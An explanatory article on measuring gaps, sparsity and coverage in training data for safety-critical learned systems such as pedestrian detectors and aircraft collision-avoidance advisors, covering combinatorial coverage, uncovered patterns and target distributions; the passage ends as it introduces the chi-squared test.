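# Measuring gaps and variation in training data to find conditions in which safety-critical learned systems may fail

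## What a training set leaves unknown

Data-set uncertainty is what remains unknown about a learned system's behaviour because its training data are finite, uneven or incomplete. It matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in driving, aviation and robotics. Engineers in these fields measure how the training examples are distributed across the conditions of use and look for conditions with few examples, because the system may behave in unintended ways there. Unintended behaviour means an output that breaks the system's safety requirements although nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a car does not brake for a person in fog even though its camera and computer work as built.

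### Behaviour taken from examples

A programmer who writes conventional software states what it should do for each kind of input. For a learned component, developers instead collect examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer, called the label. For example, the input might be a camera image and the label a set of boxes around every pedestrian in it. The component is a mathematical function, often a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes the function's numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like at dusk, so how the component treats dusk depends on the dusk images in the collection and on how the function extends the pattern between and beyond them.

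For many tasks, nobody could write a complete specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, still work for learned software. Their recurring example is the pedestrian. Developers can state a necessary condition (a pedestrian is under eight feet tall) or a sufficient one (two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected). But a leg is about as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so the sufficient condition leaves developers with much the same problem. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have a complete specification to check each stage of the work against. Salay and Czarnecki judged only about half of its recommended verification and testing methods usable without one, even for a model whose inner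 workings people can read.

In practice, developers use the training set in place of the missing part of the specification, but it is a poor substitute. A specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, whereas a training set contains only the cases that someone collected. Good results on those cases prove little, because the algorithm fitted the function to them. If the developers want the car to stop for a person half hidden behind a parked van, but no image shows one, the training data does not contain that requirement. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) concludes that, for such components in general, developers can specify the expected behaviour only in part and cannot assure it in all cases.

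### Terms for describing the data

Judging gaps in a training set requires a statement of where the system has to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to operate safely. Usage differs slightly between industries. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the learned part, where the ODD guides how data is managed, as Werner (2025) explains in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also characterises the ODD in terms of data.

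Consider an invented pedestrian detector. Its developers have 10,000 training frames, each a single camera image, and have tagged every frame by four parameters:

- weather: clear, rain, snow or fog
- light: day, dusk or night
- road type: city street, country road or motorway
- occlusion, meaning how much of the pedestrian something else hides: none, partial or heavy

Choosing one value for each parameter gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 full combinations. An even spread would put about 93 frames in each, but a fleet of cars that records whatever it encounters will not record every combination equally often.

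A condition is a combination of values for some or all of the parameters that describe a situation. "Foggy night with heavy occlusion" fixes three of the four parameters, so it covers three of the 108 full combinations, one for each road type. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 frames show this condition, all of them on city streets. Four properties of the data then need separate names.

| Property | Meaning | In the invented data |
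|---|---|---|
| Variability | How widely and how evenly the data spread over the values of the describing parameters | All four kinds of weather occur, but clear days far outnumber the rest |
| Sparsity | How few training examples lie in or near a given region of the input space | 20 frames show a foggy night with heavy occlusion; an even spread would give about 278 |
| Completeness | Whether the data contain every required condition or combination at least to a set degree | If the developers require 50 frames of every full combination, the data fail: the motorway version of this condition has none |
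| Representativeness | Whether the data follow the distribution of conditions prescribed for or expected in use | If 0.2 percent of encounters in use happen on foggy nights with heavy occlusion, 20 frames is exactly the right share |

The last two rows are in tension. A data set that accurately reflects use will contain few examples of rare situations, including many of the dangerous ones. Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for data that sufficiently cover the inputs and deliberately represent riskier inputs better.

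People also argue that a data set is complete and representative without counting any combinations. One worked example in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, concerns a network that predicts climb rates for air-traffic planning. Its data are held to be complete because the archive contains three years of flights and thousands of people use it every day, and representative because the archive covers the whole geographical area in question. The guidance notes that the model's robustness, for instance to an unknown airport or aircraft type, remains to be investigated. The argument gives no way to find out which aircraft types have few flights in the archive, though three years of flights over the right area may well contain most of what matters.

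Engineers can locate an example by its tags or by its position in feature space, where each input is represented as a list of numbers. These numbers can be measured quantities, such as speed and distance, or a network's internal representation, which it computes from an image on the way to an output. A region of feature space is sparse when few training points lie near it, whether or not anyone has named what it contains. In the invented data, a frame showing a person carrying a mattress across a city street on a clear day falls under tags with many examples, but it may lie far from every other frame in feature space.

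### A good average over a thin condition

Suppose the developers test the detector on 5,000 more frames collected in the same way, ten of which show a foggy night with heavy occlusion. The detector errs on 100 frames, including eight of those ten. Its overall accuracy of 98 percent does not show that it is only 20 percent accurate in this thinly sampled condition and a little over 98 percent accurate everywhere else.

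Overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

A = Σ p(c) · a(c)

Here p(c) is the share of test frames in condition c and a(c) is the accuracy within it. With p(c) = 0.002, going from perfect detection to total failure in the fog lowers A by only 0.2 percentage points. Ten frames are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Eight misses in ten are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Because the test frames came from the same kind of collection as the training frames, they have the same gaps. The motorway version has no training frames and probably no test frames either, so nobody will measure its error rate.

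Training works on an average too. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, examine the principle behind it, empirical risk minimisation, from the standpoint of safety. Ideally the algorithm would find the function h with the smallest risk, meaning the expected loss R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the true label and L a penalty for the discrepancy between prediction and label. Nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, so the algorithm minimises the average over the m training examples:

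R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(x_i), y_i)

The foggy frames supply 20 of the 10,000 terms in this sum. Conditions with no examples contribute no terms, so the model's output there depends entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to continue a pattern one way rather than another. Varshney and Alemzadeh also point out that L is usually an abstract distance between predicted and true values, with no connection to injury or loss of life. They define safety as reducing both risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known and one can compute the expected harm, and uncertainty, where the distribution is unknown or only partly known. Minimising average loss addresses only risk.

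The detector may still work where data are missing, but the developers have no grounds for relying on it there. Its inductive bias may happen to continue the pattern correctly, and a foggy night may look enough like a rainy one for the detector to work.

### Missing knowledge and inherent ambiguity

More foggy frames might not prevent the eight misses. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could in principle supply, and aleatoric (or "aleatory") when it belongs to the situation itself. *Uncertainty estimation*, a 2022 introduction from the Lamarr Institute, a German research institute, illustrates the epistemic kind with a pedestrian wearing a lion costume at carnival time, because a detector's training data may contain no comparable example. Its aleatoric example is a household's electricity use over the next hour, which depends on what the residents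 decide to do. Past consumption reveals their decisions only indirectly, so even a very long record will not give a perfect forecast.

Foggy nights with heavy occlusion involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The algorithm has only 20 frames to learn from, and more would help. In some frames, though, the fog and the obstacle leave so few usable pixels that a human annotator could not tell whether a person is there. Adding a thousand more frames like these would leave the error rate on them roughly unchanged. The number of training examples is therefore relevant only to the epistemic uncertainty. Errors that persist after developers fill a gap are some evidence that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, though a model too simple for the task can produce the same result.

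The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how engineers model the situation. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who only records the planets' positions repeatedly can estimate the probability of finding a planet in each place. Within that model, the scatter in the positions is aleatoric, while the error in the estimated probabilities is epistemic and shrinks with more observations. If the observer instead applies Newton's laws to the planets' starting positions and velocities, the scatter disappears. Similarly, a heat-sensing camera could make part of the ambiguity caused by fog resolvable with more data, because its input would carry information that the ordinary image lacks.

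### Known and unknown unknowns

In August 2018, when the companion standard for unsafe behaviour without a malfunction was still in draft, Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring developers to analyse and quantify the uncertainty in their data set. They divided the uncertainty due to missing knowledge into two categories. Known unknowns are missing examples similar enough to existing ones that their labels follow automatically from the existing labels. All other missing examples are unknown unknowns.

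Snow is an example of the first category. A pedestrian remains a pedestrian when it snows, so developers can add artificial snow to a labelled frame and keep the label. This lets them sample that part of the missing data by computation, without sending out a car. They have no such rule for producing the lion costume from ordinary pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki had only tentative suggestions for cases like this, such as simulating rare events or searching near the boundary of the class. Developers could also try to make a coverage argument, which would show that the safety-relevant cases very probably fall among the known cases and the known unknowns. The error rate on everything else would then not matter for safety.

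Adding artificial snow to a frame of a pedestrian does not change the correct label, but it may change the detector's output, so developers still have to train or test on the snowy frame to learn what the detector will do. Artificial snow may also differ from real snow in ways that a person would overlook but that would affect a network's output.

Other engineers use the same terms differently, which causes confusion. For Gansch and Adee, a known unknown is any gap the developers are aware of, and an unknown unknown, which they call ontological uncertainty, is a relevant aspect of the world that the developers' model omits. In the planetary example, the unknown unknown is a third planet whose pull upsets every prediction. The missing motorway frames are a known unknown in this sense as soon as someone reads the tags. Under Salay and Czarnecki's definition, they are a known unknown only if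 developers can derive them from an existing labelled frame, for instance by adding fog to a frame of a motorway on a clear night. A person in a costume that nobody has thought of is an unknown unknown under either definition, and developers will not find this case by listing the 108 combinations.

### Three layers of uncertainty in use

Kläs sorts uncertainty by where it enters when a model is in use, following a classification he and Vollmer had proposed earlier the same year. He draws the three sources as onion layers, each adding to the one inside it.

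The core source of error is model fit, the error that remains because the learned function only approximates the true relation between input and output. Developers estimate it by testing on held-back data. Part of this error is variance, which comes from the particular sample used for training, and more data can reduce it. Developers can use measurements of the training set to find conditions in which the fit rests on a handful of examples, but not to determine whether the type of model suits the task.

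The data-quality layer covers the extra uncertainty from inputs captured in poor conditions, such as low light, bad focus or low resolution. Measuring the data helps most here because, as Kläs observes, examples with the most damaging quality problems may be sparse even in a representative sample, and hard to collect. The 20 foggy frames are an example. Measuring the data gives only a count of such examples, so the error rate has to come from testing.

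Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is currently operating within the scope for which its developers built and tested it. Kläs gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser, tested on German signs, that someone uses on American roads. Before release, developers can compare the training set with the intended scope to find what is missing. Detecting whether a particular car has since left that scope requires checks on live inputs, such as "uncertainty wrappers", which attach an estimate of uncertainty to each output. The scope can also change even if the car stays in the same place. In 2017 Germany introduced, changed or retired more than 40 traffic signs, so a data set that covered every valid sign in 2016 became out of date.

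## Counting which conditions and combinations the data contain

To find conditions missing from a training set, engineers list the parameters that describe a situation and tag every example with its value for each one. They divide continuous parameters into intervals, remove combinations that cannot occur, count the examples in each remaining combination and list the combinations with too few. Their choices at each step can considerably change the result for the same data.

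Engineers count combinations as well as single values because a system may handle two values separately but fail when they occur together. Slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quote a report of car sensors that missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain and the direction of the sun. A data set could contain many frames with rain and many with low sun but none with both. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech, notes that developers who include at least one object of each type may still miss many combinations of attributes such as colour and reflectivity.

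### Listing the parameters and tagging the examples

For driving, developers can take the parameters from a published taxonomy of the ODD, which is a tree with general concepts such as weather near the top and more specific features below. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes driving scenes with part of the taxonomy in the international standard ISO 34503 and adds concepts for complex situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree and needs more general structures, such as ontologies, which also record how concepts relate. Nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so any list of parameters will be incomplete, and the count will miss the parameters it omits.

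Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes to tag a scene lasting 5 to 15 seconds. They wanted to know which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, appear in 90,000 scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They first trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, on 8,000 labelled scenes. On 2,000 further scenes, 84.5 percent of its individual labels agreed with the reference labels. They then used its output to train SCOUT, a much smaller model that reads the internal representations a car's perception software has already computed. SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the larger model. Averaged over the groups of conflicts, 82 percent of the conflicts SCOUT tagged were in the reference labels, and it found 79 percent of the conflicts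 in those labels. The reference labels came from a largely automated annotator designed by experts, so these figures do not directly measure agreement with people.

Tagging errors matter most for rare conditions. Suppose that a tagger recognises 80 percent of the frames in the invented data that show a foggy night with heavy occlusion, and wrongly gives the same tags to 0.5 percent of all other frames. It tags 16 of the 20 genuine frames and about 50 of the other 9,980, or about 66 in total. If the developers require 50 frames of this condition, the data appear to meet the requirement with only 16 genuine ones. A missed frame usually leads only to some unnecessary data collection, whereas a false tag can hide a gap. Checking 66 frames by hand is fairly quick, so it makes sense to review every frame tagged with a rare condition.

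### Choosing intervals and removing impossible combinations

Weather and road type are categorical, but speed, distance and brightness are continuous. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that engineers must reduce continuous parameters to a finite set of values before counting combinations. A cell is a combination of one interval or category for every parameter. The pedestrian detector's four parameters give 108 cells.

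The width of the intervals affects both which gaps the count reveals and what percentage of cells are filled. Suppose the developers add the pedestrian's distance, from 0 to 100 metres, as a fifth parameter. With two intervals of 50 metres, there are 216 cells. A cell for 0 to 50 metres counts as filled even if all its frames show people closer than 20 metres, so a gap at 45 metres doesn't show up in the count. With 100 intervals of one metre, there are 10,800 cells, and 10,000 frames could fill at most 93 percent of them, even if each fell in a different cell. Splitting every interval into equal parts cannot raise the share of filled cells and will usually lower it. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the interval widths.

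*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) partly addresses the problem of wide intervals by requiring a minimum number of tests in each cell and, where feasible, at least one test at both the lower and upper boundaries of every interval. A data set with tests at both boundaries of an interval cannot have all its distances bunched at one end, though it may still have a gap in the middle.

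Some cells are empty because the combination cannot occur. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, ask a domain expert to write rules that exclude such combinations, for instance a person recorded as both male and pregnant. The expert has to distinguish impossible combinations from unlikely ones. In a data set of criminal defendants, Asudeh and colleagues excluded everyone under 20 who was not single, although some people marry at 19. Drivers sometimes get out of broken-down cars on motorways, so if a developer of the pedestrian detector excluded people on motorways because walking there is illegal, the list of gaps would omit some of the most dangerous conditions.

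### Cell coverage and t-way coverage

Cell coverage is the share of required cells that contain at least n examples, a number the developers choose. In the invented data, foggy nights with heavy occlusion have 20 frames in the city cell and none in the other two. Suppose each of the remaining 105 cells holds at least 50 frames. With n = 1, cell coverage is 106 out of 108, or 98.1 percent. With n = 50, the city cell also has too few frames, and coverage drops to 105 out of 108, or 97.2 percent.

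Counting combinations of all parameters becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows, so engineers also count combinations of fewer parameters. They use t-way coverage, a measure from software testing, which here is the share of possible value combinations, across every set of t parameters, that appear in the data. In the running example, there are 63 combinations for t = 2, with 12 for each of the three pairs that include weather and 9 for each of the other three pairs. For t = 3, there are 135, with 36 for each of the three sets that include weather and 27 for the remaining set. For t = 4, there is only one set of parameters, which gives the 108 cells.

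| Parameters combined (t) | Running example: 4 parameters with 3 or 4 values | 20 parameters with 5 values each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 100 |
| 2 | 63 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 135 | 142,500 |
| 4 | 108 | 3,028,125 |
| All parameters | 108 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

With 20 parameters of five values each, there are 190 pairs of parameters and 25 value combinations per pair, which makes 4,750 two-way combinations. Each example contains 190 of these, one for each pair, so a moderately varied data set may well contain them all. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of all 20 parameters, and a billion examples could cover at most about 0.001 percent of them. Adding another parameter with five values would multiply the number of full combinations by five but add only 500 two-way combinations.

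High coverage at a small t does not rule out gaps at a larger t. In the invented data, two-way and three-way coverage are both 100 percent. The data contain fog at night on motorways (with little or no occlusion), heavy occlusion in fog on motorways (by day or at dusk) and heavy occlusion at night on motorways (in other weather). But they contain no heavy occlusion in fog at night on motorways, and only the four-way count detects this gap.

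Testers of conventional software accept this limitation because few faults depend on many parameters at once. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that the number of additional faults found drops rapidly as t rises above 2. That evidence concerns programs that people wrote, in which a fault often lies in a branch of code that runs only for particular values. A neural network has no such branches, so developers cannot assume that the same small t is enough. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) responds to criticism of combinatorial coverage in machine learning and uses the measure to select training and test sets from a collection of handwritten digits. A variant, set-difference coverage, counts the combinations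 that one data set contains and another lacks. Engineers use it to anticipate a loss of accuracy when a model moves to new data.

Kuhn and colleagues also show that two reasonable definitions of coverage can give very different percentages. Their example has four yes-or-no variables and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The six pairs of variables have 24 value combinations between them, and the tests contain 19, so total two-way coverage is 79 percent. Simple two-way coverage, a stricter measure, counts only the pairs for which the tests contain all four value combinations. Two of the six pairs qualify, so it is 33 percent. They also measured a set of over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables, which engineers had written without coverage of combinations in mind. Its simple two-way coverage was 82 percent, which suggests that a large, carefully chosen collection can fully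 cover most pairs without being designed to.

### Finding the most general gaps

A list of every missing combination soon becomes too long to use, and much of it is repetition. If the data contained no fog, the list would include all 27 cells with fog and every two-way and three-way combination with fog, although the single entry "no fog" would cover them all.

Asudeh and colleagues developed a way to report only the most general gaps. They describe a region by a pattern, which gives each parameter either a fixed value or an X for "any value". The coverage of a pattern is the number of examples that match it, and a pattern is uncovered when this number is below a threshold τ. A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern that becomes covered if any one of its fixed values is replaced by an X. In their example, τ is 1 and the data are five records with three binary parameters: 010, 001,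 000, 011 and 001. No record starts with 1, so the only maximal uncovered pattern is 1XX. Eight more specific patterns, from 1X0 to 111, are also uncovered, but the list can leave them out because 1XX includes them.

The pedestrian detector has 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320 patterns, since each parameter can also take the value X. With a threshold of 50, four patterns are uncovered. Three are the cells for foggy nights with heavy occlusion, one for each road type, and the fourth combines them under "any road type". Only the fourth is maximal, so the developers see one gap, for foggy nights with heavy occlusion. With a threshold of 1, the fourth pattern is covered because it has 20 city frames, and the list instead shows two gaps, one for country roads and one for motorways.

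The search algorithms don't have to check every pattern, because a pattern can never match more examples than a more general version of it. One algorithm starts with the pattern that fixes no values and adds them one at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as its count falls below the threshold. Another starts from the full combinations and adds up their counts to get those of more general patterns. A third, DeepDiver, tries increasingly specific patterns until it reaches an uncovered one, then moves through more general uncovered patterns until it finds a maximal one. It can then skip every pattern that is more general or more specific than that one. No algorithm can guarantee a quick search in every case, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

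Real data contain many maximal uncovered patterns. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb rental listings with 13 attributes, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand at a threshold of 50. Only one specified the value of a single attribute, and fewer than 40 specified two. They also examined records of 6,889 people from the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each value of sex, age group, race and marital status occurred at least ten times on its own, but 65 combinations were maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 10. One was widowed Hispanic people, of whom the data contained two.

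Developers therefore have to decide which gaps to fill. For instance, they can require every combination of two values to reach the threshold and accept gaps among more specific combinations. Each new example has a value for every parameter, so it may help fill several gaps at once. Finding the smallest set of new examples is computationally hard, but repeatedly choosing the combination that fills the most remaining gaps gives a good approximation. In one small example from Asudeh and colleagues, three new combinations were enough to cover six uncovered patterns. They suggest a threshold of about 30, which is a statistical rule of thumb for estimating properties of a subgroup and is not based on any vehicle safety requirement.

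### A completeness check for an aircraft system

Aviation developers have a particular reason to count cells, because EASA's guidance calls for completeness without specifying how to demonstrate it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure. The authors work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and the procedure has five steps:

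1. Group related parameters where this hides no safety-relevant difference, for example by merging the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Analyse how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and separate relations that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data.
3. Turn these relations into constraints that remove unreachable or non-critical combinations.
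4. Cut each parameter into intervals, with narrower ones where the parameter is more critical to safety.
5. Check which of the remaining cells contain at least one data point.

The data pass only if every remaining cell contains a point:

r = (remaining cells with at least one data point) / (remaining cells) = 1

This criterion requires a data point in every cell, even an unlikely one, so statistical estimates of how likely each combination is do not reduce the number of cells. Engineers could use such estimates to drop combinations with negligible probability, but only if the certification authority agrees.

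Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their vertical motion to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe its state.

| Variable | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals in the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
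| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible advisories | 9 | 1 |

The initial intervals give 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced the last aircraft-independent variable, the previous advisory, to a single interval because it keeps advisories consistent over time and does not describe the encounter's geometry. They did the same for the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flies level in all their scenarios. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells, a cut of 99.7 percent. Even full coverage of these cells would provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

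Two constraints then reduced the 192,000 cells by 60.2 percent, to 76,416. The first is a limit on relative altitude. A near mid-air collision requires the two aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute. The largest relative altitude that can still lead to a conflict in the remaining time τ, in minutes, is therefore:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 · τ) feet

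With ten seconds left, the altitude limit is about 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole altitude range is counted. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which by symmetry make up half of all cells. The altitude limit excludes about a fifth.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is true of the altitude limit as long as the other aircraft flies level, but not of the rule about aircraft moving apart. An aircraft that is 30 feet below another and descending at 200 feet per minute, with five seconds to closest approach, will pass only about 47 feet below it. That is within the 100-foot threshold, yet the rule removes this state. A wrong advisory to climb could also make a harmless encounter dangerous, and the check should help to expose such advisories.

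The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. The 1.97 million rows occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent, averaging about 300 rows per occupied cell. After the constraints were applied, 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells were occupied, or 2.62 percent. Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two-thirds of the occupied cells but only about 60 percent of all cells. A plot of relative altitude against time to closest approach showed large uncovered areas within the altitude limit.

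The other 74,415 cells are a list of gaps. Engineers can convert each one back into an altitude, a vertical rate and a time, simulate an encounter with those values and repeat the count. Each simulated encounter passes through many cells as the time decreases, so filling the gaps takes fewer encounters than there are cells. The study did not try this. It also left out grouping, because there were few variables, and divided each variable into intervals of equal width instead of adapting the intervals to criticality. The steps meant to keep the procedure manageable for large ODDs therefore remain untested.

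### Coverage of driving scenarios

A cell describes one moment, but many hazards on the road develop over several seconds. Engineers working on automated driving therefore also count scenarios, such as another car cutting in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines two types of coverage. Type I measures whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Type II measures whether the scenarios account for everything relevant in the recorded driving data.

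For Type I, they count the scenarios N(L, C) in each category C, such as "cut-in", that carry each tag L, such as "truck". With |L| tags and |C| categories, coverage is:

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n · |L| · |C|)

The sum runs over every pair of tag and category. The minimum caps each pair's count at the required number n, so thousands of ordinary scenarios cannot make up for a shortage of rare ones.

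They tested the formula on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and applied 18 tags to them. Coverage was 100 percent at n = 10, because even the rarest pair occurred 12 times, and it declined at higher values of n. The most common pair occurred 102,308 times. The tags describe the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles, but not weather or light, so the 100 percent figure doesn't measure coverage of conditions such as fog.

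For Type II coverage, de Gelder and colleagues measured the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75 percent. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted a category. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100 percent. A less informative pair of categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also reach 100 percent on any road data. Software that detects scenarios where none exist inflates Type II coverage too. To catch some of these problems, they also measured the share of nearby vehicles that play a part in some scenario. Among vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share was 100 percent only up to 10 metres away, and it fell substantially when they included vehicles in other lanes.

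High values of both types are hard to achieve together because accounting for everything in the recordings requires many categories. Some of these are rare, which makes it harder to collect n scenarios for every tag. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify what values would be adequate.

The 68 conflict types in SCOUT are another set of categories, focused on dangerous interactions. Yildiz and colleagues report how accurately their models label the conflicts, which is the tagging step, but not what share of the types reaches a required number of examples. For 45 of the types, the split between scenes with and without the conflict was more uneven than 70 to 30.

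*What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann et al., 2025) adapts Type I coverage to the training data of trajectory planners, which choose the path a car will follow. It represents each scene as a graph that links the car to nearby lanes, crossings and other road users, then searches the graph for nine patterns, including driving on a roundabout, approaching a pedestrian crossing and having a vehicle ahead. The coverage of a scene is min(n, c)/n, where c is the number of training scenes with the same combination of patterns, so coverage reaches its maximum of 1 when there are at least n such scenes.

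In data from the public NuPlan collection, they found 116,838 scenes on straight roads in Singapore but only 287 on roundabouts. For Boston the figures were 50,826 and 50. The scenes are half a second apart, so Boston's 50 roundabout scenes add up to about 25 seconds of driving. Frames this close together differ little, so one slow drive around a roundabout could meet a threshold of 50 frames without the variety of 50 separate visits. Developers who want varied examples should count drives or locations as well as frames. In Boston 1,618 scenes matched none of the nine patterns, as did 5,457 in Singapore. In one of these, the car appeared to be in a car park. Such scenes can point to patterns missing from the list.

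### How much one example in a cell proves

A cell can count as covered if it contains a single example, but one example proves little about the other inputs in that cell. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. They cite a model from software testing in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state and the disturbance reaches the output. A data point in a cell satisfies only the first condition.

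A detector may work in a cell that contains no data, but showing that it does requires test examples from that cell. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of examples. If the system handles one randomly chosen test example correctly, its error rate in that cell could still be as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 correct results out of 30, this upper limit falls to about 10 percent, and with 300 out of 300, to about 1 percent. Requiring 300 tests in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS cells would take nearly 23 million data points, so developers have to reserve test sets of this size for the cells that matter most.

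Training examples have a different limitation, which is that a single frame among 10,000 may hardly affect the model. Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it on Boston scenes. They gave each scene a score that rises with its coverage in the training data and falls with its complexity. Scenes with higher scores tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.1. They suggest that the nine patterns may omit road features that affect the planner. The planner also chose a correct path in some low-scoring scenes.

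## Comparing the spread of the data with the conditions expected in use

If a cell needs only one example, it counts as covered whether it holds one or a million. Engineers therefore also check the range of the data along each parameter, and whether common and rare values appear in the proportions expected in use. They usually examine one parameter at a time.

### How widely and evenly one parameter spreads

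Range utilisation is the length of the interval the data span, divided by the length of the range stated in the ODD. If the ODD allows a pedestrian to be 0 to 100 metres away, and the nearest and farthest pedestrians in the data are at 5 and 85 metres, range utilisation is 80 percent. It depends only on the two extreme examples, so a single frame with a pedestrian at 98 metres would raise it to 93 percent. Data running from 50 to 150 metres would score 100 percent, although they leave half of the stated range empty.

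Bin coverage would reveal that empty half. It is the share of a parameter's intervals, or bins, that contain at least one example, so it is cell coverage for a single parameter. Like range utilisation, it does not measure how many examples each bin holds.

Entropy takes the numbers into account. If q_i is the share of the data in category i, then:

H = −Σ q_i · log₂ q_i

A second invented collection for the pedestrian detector has 8,000 frames by day, 1,500 at dusk and 500 at night. Its entropy for light is about 0.88 bits, which is 56 percent of the maximum. An even spread over the three categories would give that maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. Swapping the day and night counts would leave the entropy unchanged, because it depends only on the proportions and not on which category has each one.

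In its guidance on machine learning, EASA also suggests using entropy to find regions of a data set so complex that the data probably do not represent them well enough. The result depends on what engineers compute the entropy from, such as pixels or labels, and EASA tells them to choose carefully.

### Choosing a target distribution

Whether 5 percent of frames at night is too few depends on how often the system will work at night. The developers need a target distribution, which is the distribution of a parameter against which they judge the data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out an order in which to look for one:

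1. Use representative data from real operations, if they exist.
2. Otherwise, use data from representative simulations.
3. Failing that, make a physically motivated assumption, such as a uniform or normal distribution.
4. If no such assumption is reasonable, rely on expert knowledge or an existing standard.
5. If none of these is available, flag the parameter as undefined and investigate further.

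Developers record where each target comes from and the reason for it. Starting with operational data is sensible, but someone has to establish that those data are representative. Suppose a company's test cars drive mostly during office hours, and its engineers use the cars' logs to set a target of 80 percent day, 15 percent dusk and 5 percent night. If customers do a quarter of their driving at night, training data that match this target perfectly will still contain too little night driving.

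Engineers also have to decide what unit the target distribution counts, because night might account for 25 percent of driving time but a smaller share of encounters with pedestrians. A distribution taken from simulations likewise largely reflects the assumptions in the scenario generator.

Two targets from the aviation study illustrate the third and fourth steps. When two aircraft approach each other without accelerating, the time to closest approach falls steadily. A computer that records the encounter at a fixed rate therefore stores about the same number of rows for each second of that time, which justifies a uniform target. For vertical rate, Stefani and colleagues assume a normal distribution because aircraft mostly fly at stable rates of climb or descent and extreme rates are rare. This second argument is weaker because it supports a distribution with separate peaks for climbing, level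 flight and descending at least as well as a single bell curve.

### The chi-squared test and its dependence on sample size

The chi-squared test compares the number of examples O_i in each of k bins with the number expected under the target, n · p_i, where n is the size of the data set and p_i the target share:

χ² = Σ (O_i − n · p_i)² / (n · p_i)

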